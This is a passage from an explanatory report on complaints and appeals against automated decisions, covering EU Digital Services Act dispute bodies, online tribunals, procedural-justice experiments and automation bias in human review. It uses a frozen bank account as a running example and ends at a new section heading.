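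It is uncertain how much of the recent growth AI has caused. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) covers 84 surges in demand for government services across 11 jurisdictions. It includes a surge only if officials or another reputable source had linked it to AI. Requests had become more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. But some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release, and the method cannot establish cause. In a year when AI use was rising, new complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service fell by 30%, mainly because of changes in car-loan and credit card cases. Rosenbaum points out in *Generative complaints* that it is also unknown whether AI-assisted complaints succeed more often.

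Overloaded offices can charge a fee, limit how much people may submit, hire staff or use AI themselves. Schmitz and colleagues observe that fees work fastest but deter poorer people most. The Financial Ombudsman Service avoided this problem in April 2025 by charging professional representatives while keeping the service free for consumers. The share of complaints that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% to 18% in a year. The charge probably contributed, though the kinds of case also changed. However, it does nothing to limit long submissions that consumers produce themselves with free chatbots.

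Ombudsmen need to be careful when they use AI themselves. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) promises that humans will decide every complaint that passes triage, the initial sorting stage. It does not rule out automated decisions during triage, but it gives people a right to ask for human review. A woman who complains that an algorithm refused her benefits could therefore have her complaint rejected by a second algorithm, and she would need to know that she could ask for a human to review it.

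### Four online systems

eBay runs the best-known commercial system. A buyer whose parcel has not arrived picks the problem from a list, the seller can offer a refund or show that the parcel was delivered, and eBay decides if they cannot agree. Colin Rule, who used to run dispute resolution for eBay and PayPal, has put the volume at about 60 million disputes a year, with software handling roughly 90% of them without eBay's staff. Sellers take part because eBay can refund the buyer at their expense and restrict their accounts. eBay also has a commercial reason to run the system well, since buyers who trust it are more likely to come back.

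The EU's platform for complaints about online shopping had no such leverage. From 2016 it forwarded a consumer's complaint to the trader, and if both sides agreed on a dispute body, it sent the case there. Traders had to display a link to the platform, but most had no duty to respond to complaints. Each year two to three million people visited the site, but only about 200 cases reached a dispute body. Some traders contacted the customer directly after a complaint, so the platform also helped people whose cases never got that far. The EU closed it in July 2025.

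British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is a public body whose decisions can be enforced like court orders. It handles small claims of up to $5,000, condominium disputes, some car accident claims and a few other matters. People start with the Solution Explorer, a free website that asks questions and offers legal information and template letters. If someone makes a claim, the two sides can negotiate online, and then a case manager tries to help them agree. If they still disagree, a tribunal member decides. According to the tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025), more than 99% of participants chose to use the online services.

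People used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times that year, and a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The Civil Resolution Tribunal suggests that many of the other users resolved their disputes themselves. No doubt some did, but others may have given up. The tribunal's figures for one month in 2026 show how 548 small claims ended.

| Result | Small claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 232 | 42% |
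| Default or non-compliance decision | 190 | 35% |
| Final decision | 104 | 19% |
| Agreement | 22 | 4% |

Agreements were rare for a tribunal that emphasizes settling so much, although some of the withdrawn claims may have been settled privately. The tribunal made almost two-thirds of its rulings because someone did not respond or stopped taking part. Ordinary courts have the same problem. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil justice statistics quarterly* (2026) reports that 94% of civil judgments in England and Wales in late 2025 were by default. Courts there hear a different mix of cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tribunal gets more people to respond. But a company that ignores the tribunal may lose and have to pay, while traders could usually ignore the EU platform without losing anything.

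The Civil Resolution Tribunal is slow even though it operates online. The average dispute took 277 days in 2024/25, up from 208 the year before, because new cases had grown faster than its budget. It resolved claims about intimate images in 58 days on average by prioritizing them and giving each applicant a case manager from the start. Protection orders are free, and the applicant can send the order to a website to get the picture taken down. A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself would get more direct help there than from a complaint under the EU's AI Act. Participants seem satisfied with everything except the delays, but the tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for August had only 28 responses.

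Utah's courts started an online programme for small claims in 2018, in which the parties exchange messages and a volunteer facilitator helps them negotiate. A defendant who didn't register on the site within 14 days of receiving the court papers could lose by default, even if she might have won the case. In 2020, University of Arizona researchers watched people try to use the programme and found that many had trouble with the first steps, such as getting from the paper summons to the website and registering. The study tested the site's usability, so it doesn't show whether people who got past those steps had fairer results than in a courtroom.

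### Would this work for a frozen account?

eBay's system did well partly because sellers could not ignore it. The bank in the savings club example is in a similar position, since it has to deal with the Financial Ombudsman Service whether it wants to or not. The software company that built the fraud model does not, so an online service that wanted the developer's evidence would need a contract or a law to get it.

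The remedy also has to be simple to carry out. eBay can move money from seller to buyer almost at once. A bank can unfreeze an account and pay compensation without anyone else's help, so an online process suits the customer's own problem. It is poorly suited to changing the model's threshold, because staff would have to test the new setting first.

Establishing the facts is the hardest part. In a dispute over a parcel, eBay already holds the listing, the payment and often the tracking record. The bank's files also show when the account was frozen and which payments failed, so the customer's losses should be fairly easy to work out. But whether the bank acted reasonably in freezing her account may depend on the risk score, what produced it and how often similar scores turned out to be false alarms. The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked the regulator to make firms explain clearly, both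 to it and to the customer, how AI contributed to a decision, and to clarify what records firms must keep. Until firms do so, an online form could quickly establish that the customer missed her rent, but not whether the bank had a good reason to freeze her account.

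## What have millions of appeals against platform decisions shown?

An outside reviewer who cannot see why a bank froze an account can hardly judge whether the freeze was reasonable. The EU has run into the same problem with social media, where it gives people two chances to challenge a platform's decisions about which posts and accounts to allow.

Both are in the Digital Services Act (DSA). Under Article 20, a platform must let users complain to it when it removes a post, suspends an account or refuses to take down something they reported. It may not decide these complaints by software alone. A user who is still unhappy can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body under Article 21, which a national regulator must have certified as independent and expert. The body normally has 90 days to rule. Its ruling does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith.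 Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, attribute this to fears that binding rulings would in effect privatise the courts.

Platform moderation is probably the largest test so far of appeals against decisions that software makes or helps to make. Users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in two years. By comparison, Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors filed about 470,000 appeals in 2024. The published totals rarely separate decisions by software from those by human moderators, so a high reversal rate might come from a crude classifier (software that sorts posts into allowed and forbidden), rushed staff or vague rules.

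### Complaints to the platform

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions, or 30% of those that users appealed internally. The outside bodies handle far fewer disputes, reviewing just over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

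The 30%, like American health insurers' overturn rates, is not an error rate. The Commission also gives only one percentage for the whole period, so readers cannot tell whether platforms made fewer mistakes as reversals accumulated.

People who want someone else's post taken down may do much worse, judging by HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025). HateAid, a German organisation that supports people abused online, tested five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. It reported 301 posts and comments that its lawyers considered very likely to be illegal, such as incitement to hatred, and made 134 internal complaints when platforms left them up. Of these complaints, 24% succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

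The fall was steepest at Meta, where the success rate dropped from 37.5% to 6% on Facebook and from 33% to zero on Instagram. Meta also became much quicker to answer. TikTok's rate fell from 19% to zero, while X's rose slightly, from 18% to 21%. YouTube had no way to complain about a decision to leave up a reported comment.

Meta loosened its rules on some political and religious content in January 2025, which may explain part of its decline. HateAid objects that Meta's rules cannot make illegal content legal, and cites insults that Facebook removed in 2024 and similar ones it left up in 2025.

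HateAid's results do not contradict the Commission's, because the Commission mainly described users whose own posts or accounts a platform had restricted, whereas HateAid complained only about other people's posts. HateAid says its sample is not representative, and it made so few complaints that a handful of different answers would have changed the percentages noticeably. Some refusals may have been right, since HateAid's lawyers, not a court, had judged the posts illegal.

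HateAid also suspected that software alone was answering some complaints. In 2024 TikTok dealt with 76% of them in exactly 30 minutes, and over the whole test X dealt with 88% in less than an hour. X says that people oversee every report and complaint. The timing is suspicious but proves little, because TikTok's pattern could also arise if people made the decisions and a system sent them out every half hour. Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* how it enforces the ban on fully automated answers. Germany's regulator has investigated platforms for inadequate complaint systems (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

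### What Appeals Centre Europe decided

Eleven certified bodies were taking cases by September 2026. One of the busiest is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which opened in November 2024 and covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and a few other services. It decides whether a platform applied its own rules correctly, taking human rights into account, but not whether a post is illegal.

When it accepts a case, the Centre asks the platform for the disputed post or, if the platform suspended an account, for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If the platform doesn't supply the post within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. When a user wants a post taken down, staff can sometimes avoid a default decision by following the link to the post, which is still online. They cannot do that if the platform has already removed the post.

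Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. It upheld the platform in 1,193 cases, overturned it after a review in 1,714 and made default decisions in the other 7,378. The table breaks the decisions down by what the user challenged. The default figures for each type of dispute are approximate, and the one for suspended accounts is the total minus the others.

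| What the user challenged | Default decisions | Reviewed cases | Overturned, as a share of reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | about 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | about 1,200 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | about 1,100 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| All disputes | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

The Centre's overturn rate depends on whether default decisions count. Its staff looked at the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. If default decisions are included, users won 9,092 of 10,285 cases, or 88%.

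### Why neither figure is the platforms' error rate

A default decision doesn't show whether the post broke the rules. Even assuming that the Centre's own reviews were always correct, the platforms could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% to 88% of the 10,285 cases. The share is 17% if they were right in every case they failed to document, and 88% if they were wrong in all of those cases.

In the few account suspension cases where the platform sent the post, the Centre overturned only about a third of the suspensions. If the same proportion held for the rest, most of the default decisions would have favoured people whose accounts the platform had rightly suspended. But platforms may have found it easier to send posts that supported their side, so the proportion may not hold for the other 5,000 or so cases.

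The 59% overturn rate depends heavily on who complained and about what. Almost half of the reviewed cases (1,433) concerned posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and the Centre overturned 70% of those decisions. Without those cases, the overall rate would be 48%. Three campaign groups submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, often to build evidence of a pattern as well as to get a particular post removed, so they had good reason to choose clear violations.

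The rate for reviewed cases rose to 74% in the year to September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The Centre started taking fraud cases only in December 2025. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* reports that the Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 suspected scams that platforms had left up. A larger share of such cases would raise the overall rate even if platforms' moderation had not changed.

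The reviewed cases still show that platforms often misapply their own rules in disputes that reach an independent reviewer. In these disputes, they make mistakes more often on hate speech and scams than on, for example, reported misinformation, where the Centre agreed with 69% of platforms' decisions to leave posts up.

### Do platforms follow the rulings?

The best figures on this come from User Rights in Berlin, which became Germany's first certified body in August 2024 (Etteldorf). *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, presents its 2025 data. Eder and Russo work for User Rights.

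User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 (49%) as inadmissible. Many users evidently could not tell what the law allowed them to challenge, since about half of the rejected cases fell outside Article 21. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, and in 72.1% of those where it could carry out a full legal review. In cases about restricted content where the platform should have supplied the post, User Rights decided 66% without enough information for such a review, and almost all of those rulings favoured the user.

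It then checked what happened to the content. The outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok, but only about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change, and cases in which the platform backed down before a ruling. They therefore don't measure exactly how often each platform obeyed adverse rulings. Users got what they asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

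Much of users' success comes from platforms backing down early. User Rights starts by sending the user's explanation to the platform and inviting it to reconsider, and 35.8% of completed cases ended with the platform reversing its decision at this stage. One platform reversed itself in more than half of its cases and another in about 2%. An early reversal is probably better for the user than a ruling, since she gets her post back sooner and doesn't have to wonder whether the platform will comply.

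Appeals Centre Europe's experience was worse. It sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions in the three campaign groups' cases and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. The platforms rejected the rest or did not reply. TikTok's good record with User Rights therefore may not extend to every body or every kind of dispute. In one case, the Centre told TikTok that a video broke its rules because someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The video was still online in mid-April 2026.

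A user's chances also depend on which dispute settlement body they choose. HateAid took 50 cases to four of these bodies, and half were still undecided after 90 days. ADROIT in Malta had decided none of its 11 cases, and RTR in Austria had decided one of 14. Results were much better at User Rights, where platforms removed 73% of the content in HateAid's cases.

### Who pays for the rulings?

The dispute bodies' own staff decide which cases are eligible, rule on them and compile the statistics, and they have an interest in showing that people need the service. The bodies also get most of their income from fees that platforms pay. Jahangir (2025) explains in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* that Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta created and funded to review its moderation.

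Sullivan and colleagues, whose industry group works with platforms, argue that the fees reward quantity over quality. Users choose the body and pay nothing, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. A body that charged users even a small fee would lose them to free competitors. Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro fee but never charged it, and in March 2026 Hungary's body dropped its fee of about ten euros.

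In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory game that recreated content moderation, with an outside reviewer whose rulings bound the platform. Users had to pay a noticeable fee to complain. If they won, the platform refunded the fee and paid the reviewer. Platforms made more accurate decisions under these conditions. The Commission's first draft of the DSA adopted this fee model, but the final law made rulings non-binding and user fees optional, so the experiment is poor evidence that the current system makes platforms more accurate.

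The platforms' critique has some merit, but free access matters to a teenager who has lost an account, and companies that pay for every case prefer fewer cases. The incentives are also roughly the reverse of those in employment arbitration, because the user chooses who decides and the most likely repeat customer is a campaign group with thousands of posts to report. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a body that opened in September, announced that platforms will pay the costs of decisions that go against them. If a body earned nothing when a platform won, it would have a financial reason to rule for users.

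None of this proves that the rulings are biased. Sullivan and colleagues call for empirical research on the fees. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which the European Commission paid outside researchers to write, treats fees and compliance as two of the system's five main problem areas.

### What the platforms say

YouTube told journalists in 2025 that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data. It also pointed out that it has its own internal appeals, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The privacy concern has some basis, because a deleted post may contain private information about people not involved in the dispute. At that point the Centre had received nothing from YouTube and had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about it, according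 to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025).

Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, told Jahangir in an interview that YouTube's explanation was misleading. He said that the Centre complied with EU data protection law and had agreed data-sharing terms with Meta, TikTok and Pinterest in far less time than it had spent talking to YouTube. Later events support him. YouTube signed an agreement and sent its first posts, but between October 2025 and September 2026 the Centre received only two of the more than 850 items it requested from Google, YouTube's owner, so privacy terms can't have been the only obstacle. YouTube also maintains that comments fall outside the DSA, which the Centre disputes.

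Other platforms gave practical explanations. Courthouse News reports that TikTok often said it could not locate a post. This may often be true, since Eder and colleagues note that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision through their separate internal systems. But a platform that cannot find the post behind a suspension has a serious problem, because its internal reviewers presumably need that post too. In some suspension cases, platforms sent only the text of the user's profile, or argued that Article 21 did not cover users who had repeatedly shared suspect content. Meta has recently begun to share somewhat more material about suspended accounts.

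Whatever the reason for a default, the platform loses little beyond the fee. Unlike a company that ignores British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a platform that ignores Appeals Centre Europe doesn't have to follow the resulting ruling and can keep the account suspended. The Centre hears every week from users frustrated by this. *The New Era of Online Platform Dispute Settlement* (2026) warns that non-binding rulings may discourage people who already expect the process to be a burden.

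### Have rulings changed any policy or classifier?

There is no clear public example of a platform changing how it moderates in response to an outside body's rulings. Appeals Centre Europe's report for the year to March 2026 describes individual corrections, such as those involving a Romanian user's TikTok account and a Czech photographer's picture on Facebook, but no rewritten rule or retrained classifier. Eder and colleagues explain how platforms could use rulings to clarify their policies, retrain moderators or adjust the thresholds in their software, but give no case of a platform doing so. Platforms may have made such changes without announcing them. They often don't tell the outside bodies whether they have restored a post.

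In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) argues that many rulings together reveal recurring mistakes, and that the DSA gives platforms a reason to pay attention to them, though he does not expect one dispute to change a policy. The largest platforms must identify and reduce what the law calls systemic risks, and Article 35 lists carrying out the outside bodies' decisions as one way to do that.

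The Slovak group digiQ provided the sort of evidence he has in mind. It submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants, Muslims and others, most of them in Slovak, that the platforms' automated filters had missed or the platforms had not assessed at all. The Centre found that 84% of the posts it reviewed broke the rules. An engineer could reasonably suspect that the filters handle Slovak badly, and could use the posts to test them. The Centre passed the findings of digiQ and two other groups to the Commission and national regulators for their report on systemic risks. But the platforms left most of the posts in the three groups' cases online.

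The clearest change so far came through a regulator. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made promises by Meta legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge its decisions. Users will be able to reach the reporting form in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

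Complaints may have contributed to this. HateAid complained about Meta to the German regulator in June 2025, and two months later the Irish regulator told HateAid that the complaint had become part of the Commission's proceedings. But the Commission had already opened its case against Meta in April 2024. Unlike Appeals Centre Europe, it can also fine a platform that breaks its promises. The promises concern how people report posts and contest decisions, so they should help a Slovak user report a hateful post that the filter missed, but they won't make the filter better at recognising such posts.

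## Do appeals make AI decisions more accurate, or only more acceptable?

Meta's promised two-click form should make complaining less irritating, whether or not Meta then corrects more of its mistakes. People who run appeals usually want both. *User Appeals*, guidance from TSPA, a professional association for people who moderate online platforms, puts correcting errors first among the purposes of an appeal and also mentions letting users have their voices heard. An appeal can serve one purpose without the other, because someone who loses may still feel that the process was fair. Most experiments on appeals against algorithms have measured that feeling, and very few have looked at what the appeals changed.

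### Why people accept decisions that go against them

Psychologists use the term procedural justice for how fair a process seems to the person going through it. *Procedural Justice and the Rule of Law* (Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler, 2011) reviews research showing that people who lose feel better about the result if the process seemed fair, and that winners are less pleased if it did not. In a study of mediation by Dean Pruitt and colleagues, the perceived fairness of the session was the best predictor of whether people were keeping to their agreement six months later, ahead of how good or fair they thought the terms were.

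People mainly judge a process by whether they could tell their side, whether the decision-maker was neutral and seemed to be sincerely trying to do the right thing, and whether they were treated with courtesy and respect. A bank could do well on all of these and still refuse to unfreeze the savings club organiser's account. It would have to invite her to explain the payments, apply the same rule to her as to everyone else, and reply politely with reasons that addressed what she said.

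Psychologists disagree about why this matters so much to people. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, whose experiments in the 1970s started the field, thought people wanted a fair process because it would produce a fair result. On their account, the customer wants to explain her savings club because the bank may then reverse its decision. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also care because the way an authority treats them shows them whether it regards them as valued members of the group, so a form letter hurts even if the decision is right. More recently, Kees van den Bos and colleagues have suggested that people use the process as a clue when they can't judge the result. That would often apply to AI decisions, since the customer doesn't know how the model scored anyone else.

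An experiment that Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990 helps to separate the first two explanations. The experimenter asked some students for their views before setting how much work they had to do, told others that the amount was final before asking for their views, and did not consult the rest. Students who were consulted too late to change anything still thought the process fairer than those who were not consulted did, though less fair than those who were consulted in time did. So people seem to value being heard for its own sake, and to value it more when it might affect the decision.

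In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair the students thought the process was, but actually speaking did not. An appeal button could therefore improve a bank's reputation even among customers who never use it.

### Experiments on appeals against algorithms

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online experiment on social media moderation. None of the appeal designs made participants see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, but also to the use of automation and the system's overall inconsistency, which reversing one decision would not fix.

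This seems to conflict with the 1990 experiment. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) points out that the participants were responding to hypothetical cases in which the appeal could not succeed, which may explain the difference. Their answers therefore show whether a failed appeal is better than none, not what people think of a process that sometimes corrects mistakes.

Results were more favourable when people only read about a right to appeal. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about Kim, a fictional bank customer whose loan application had failed. The researchers randomly varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a bank employee checked cases where the algorithm had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the result. They also varied whether the loan was for a house or a holiday,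 which made little difference to the main results.

Explanations strongly improved ratings of the information Kim received (partial eta squared of 0.22). This statistic is the share of variation in ratings that one factor accounts for, after excluding the variation explained by other factors, and researchers conventionally call 0.14 or more a large effect. The right to contest the decision improved ratings of the process (0.14). Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect on those ratings (less than 0.01).

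Even so, participants did not think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's say at −1.84 on average without an appeal. The rating rose to −0.81 if Kim could object and send new information, and to −0.65 if a different human would make a new decision. Participants were judging a stranger's rejection and never learned whether an appeal would have helped.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) cite a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, which found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Wang and colleagues ran their own experiment with 1,919 American job seekers, who each chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that a job seeker would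 pick a system.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being picked |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI makes suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human decides among the applicants AI lets through, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A rejected applicant can have a human look again | 15.6 |
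| An applicant can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The value job seekers placed on an appeal differed by less than three percentage points between a system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and one that wrongly rejects 30%. If they wanted appeals only to correct errors, the difference should have been much larger, because three times as many people would need one. Job seekers may want a second look as a matter of respect. They may also have doubted that a bad employer's appeals would work, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its appeals were free and took no time.

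Evidence is mixed on whether human involvement changes how people see AI decisions. Oversight made no difference to how people judged Kim's loan. But in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) gave 223 people a scenario about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. Participants considered a human working with AI more able and more benevolent than AI alone. These experiments measured feelings and preferences, not corrected errors, so they could not show whether the human would have made better decisions.

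The closest thing to a test of results is a four-month field experiment that Atreja and colleagues ran in r/pics, a Reddit community of more than 29 million users. Volunteer moderators there ban people who break the rules. When banned users appealed, the researchers randomly assigned some to answer questions about their behaviour and the rules before a moderator would see the appeal. About 70% of this group gave up, including 91% of those who had used toxic language. Moderators still granted roughly as many appeals as in the group that went through the normal process.

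The extra questions apparently put off mostly people who would have lost anyway, which saved the volunteers a lot of work. But nobody checked which bans were wrong. A moderator who routinely refused good appeals would have refused them in both groups, and the figures would look the same. These bans were also imposed by people, who may forgive a user who apologises more readily than a bank's fraud team would unfreeze an account.

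### Is the second look independent?

Suppose the customer appeals, and a bank employee opens her file. He first sees a risk score of 94 out of 100. By the time he reads her explanation of the savings club, he already half believes that she is laundering money. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and to check less because of it.

Automated advice can sway skilled people too. Darapaneni and colleagues cite research in which flight crews followed automated advice they would not have chosen themselves, and dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. They also describe an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the number.

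Deference to AI can be hard to detect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) distinguishes between how well people can tell true cases from false ones and how much evidence they need before they say yes. The experiment compared AI that makes a recommendation with AI that helps people weigh hypotheses. Recommendations did not improve people's ability to tell cases apart, but they made people say yes on weaker evidence. Experts did the task better than novices but were just as prone to this shift. A bank that monitored only its reviewers' overall accuracy could miss it.

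A better model may make the problem worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when they had a higher-quality one. The usual explanation is that people stop paying attention when the software is nearly always right. Attitudes to AI also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on checking AI suggestions, they predicted people's performance better than demographic characteristics did.

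A reviewer who defers to the model corrects fewer of its errors. If he would reopen a share *s* of wrongly frozen accounts without seeing the score, but goes along with the model in a share *d* of cases, he will reopen *s* × (1 − *d*) of them. For example, a reviewer who would catch 60% of the errors alone but defers half the time catches 30%. Darapaneni and colleagues list some known remedies, such as having the reviewer record his own view before he sees the recommendation.

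Judges are an exception. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal cases, mostly in the United States, and concludes that the scores had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often overrode them. Perhaps this is because judges are used to deciding for themselves and don't answer to whoever bought the software. Complaints handlers with daily targets are in a weaker position to override a system, so the evidence on judges may not apply to them.

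Independence does not guarantee accuracy either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions, and Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which human intervention made automated decisions less accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi represent an algorithm's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded data, and a human's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is relevant information the algorithm lacked and *ε* is noise, such as tiredness or an irrelevant impression of the person.

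An employee who rereads the bank's records has the same data as the model (*X*), plus some noise. He may weigh the data better than the model did, but he is more likely to improve on the decision if the appeal brings in information the model lacked (*U*). For the savings club, that would be the members' list with its payout dates. An appeal form that accepts no attachments could keep out the evidence that would show the model was wrong.

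To detect deference, researchers need to know what the same reviewers would have decided without the model. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions that the same 48 participants made alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation of its fairness. The explanations made the decisions fairer, but the sample was small and the participants were recruits from an online panel, not parole officers.

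### When AI reviews the complaint

A company can also have software answer the appeal. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deciding internal complaints by software alone, although HateAid suspected that some do. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) examines how activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQ users experienced automated appeals after losing posts or accounts. The study identified loopholes that leave room for discrimination, but it did not measure how often the software was wrong.

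People generally prefer a human reviewer. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, theorised that this is because a human seems easier to influence, and found that the preference was stronger among people who wanted more control over their lives. A reviewer who is open to persuasion can respond to charm, fluent English or tears as well as to new evidence, so the reviewer people prefer is not necessarily the most accurate.

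An AI reviewer may repeat the original system's errors if the two systems are similar. Suppose each wrongly flags 20% of savings clubs. If their errors are unrelated, they will both wrongly flag only 4% of the clubs (0.2 × 0.2). If they make the same errors, perhaps because they learned from the same fraud data, the figure is still 20% and the appeal corrects no errors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) raises a related worry about science, where AI suggestions could make reviewers' opinions converge even if humans still write the reviews.

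There is still a good argument for AI review. Human reviewers are expensive, so companies ask them to look only at contested decisions. Software could recheck every frozen account, including those of customers who never complain. Whether this would help depends on how much the second system and its evidence differ from the original ones. There are few direct measurements of how accurately AI reviews complaints.

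### Can a pleasant process do harm?

Robert MacCoun, an American psychologist and legal scholar, called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" in 2005. If courtesy and a hearing make people accept losses, an organisation can use both to win acceptance for bad decisions. A bank might find it cheaper to train staff to write sympathetic letters than to fix its fraud model.

Some evidence supports this worry. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that settings for controlling a news feed made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, found that offering an appeal can give a company's algorithmic decisions a "legitimacy dividend". The company could gain this legitimacy without correcting many errors.

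Appeals can also correct individual decisions without fixing the cause of the errors. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's software suspended Native American users because it mistook surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes for fake ones. Many users appealed, and Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but Facebook did not change the software until the community went to the press. Brown Eyes was still dissatisfied after his success and publicly urged others to fight back.

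That is one reason not to overstate the objection. Another is that the appeals in Vaccaro's 2020 experiment did not improve people's opinion of the system, so a process that never helps anyone may not placate people for long.

Defenders of procedural justice also reply that respect is worth having even when it doesn't change the decision. A woman who has lost access to her money is better off if someone listens to her and explains the decision than if she hears nothing, and the job seekers' choices suggest that many people would agree. Reasons also help her decide what evidence to send. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri adds that accuracy alone does not give anyone the right to decide. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Abiri argues that people subject to AI decisions need a credible second look, with remedies that correct both the result and the rules behind it.

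The reply is convincing as long as the process is honest. If the bank tells the customer that a reviewer will consider her evidence, but the reviewer has no time to read it or no power to unfreeze the account, the bank's courtesy is a kind of deception. Her satisfaction is then a poor measure of whether the appeal helped her.

### How to test whether appeals help

A better measure is the percentage of wrong decisions that an appeal process corrects, calculated separately for different groups. Satisfaction scores and overturn rates cannot provide this figure because they leave out people who never appealed.

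Suppose the bank wrongly freezes the accounts of 100 customers who write English easily and 100 who do not. In the first group, 40 appeal and 30 get their accounts back. In the second, 10 appeal and 8 succeed. The second group has the higher success rate, 80% against 75%, and might well report being just as satisfied. But appeals corrected only 8 of the 100 errors in that group, compared with 30 in the first.

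The bank could find the wrong decisions by having experts check a random sample of frozen accounts, as the inspector general did with Medicare Advantage denials. The experts should not see the model's score or the outcome of any appeal, since they could defer to these as easily as the bank's own staff could. They should also contact the customers, because the bank's records may not contain the evidence that would clear them. They should count the mistakes that appeals introduce too, such as a reviewer reopening a fraudster's account.

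The bank could then randomly assign appeals to reviewers who see the score at once or to reviewers who see it only after recording their own view. It could compare how many errors each group corrects. The main obstacle is sample size. If 5% of freezes are wrong, experts would have to check about 2,000 to find 100 errors, and about 4,000 to find 100 in each of two groups with that error rate.

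## When have complaint channels hidden a failure in an automated system?

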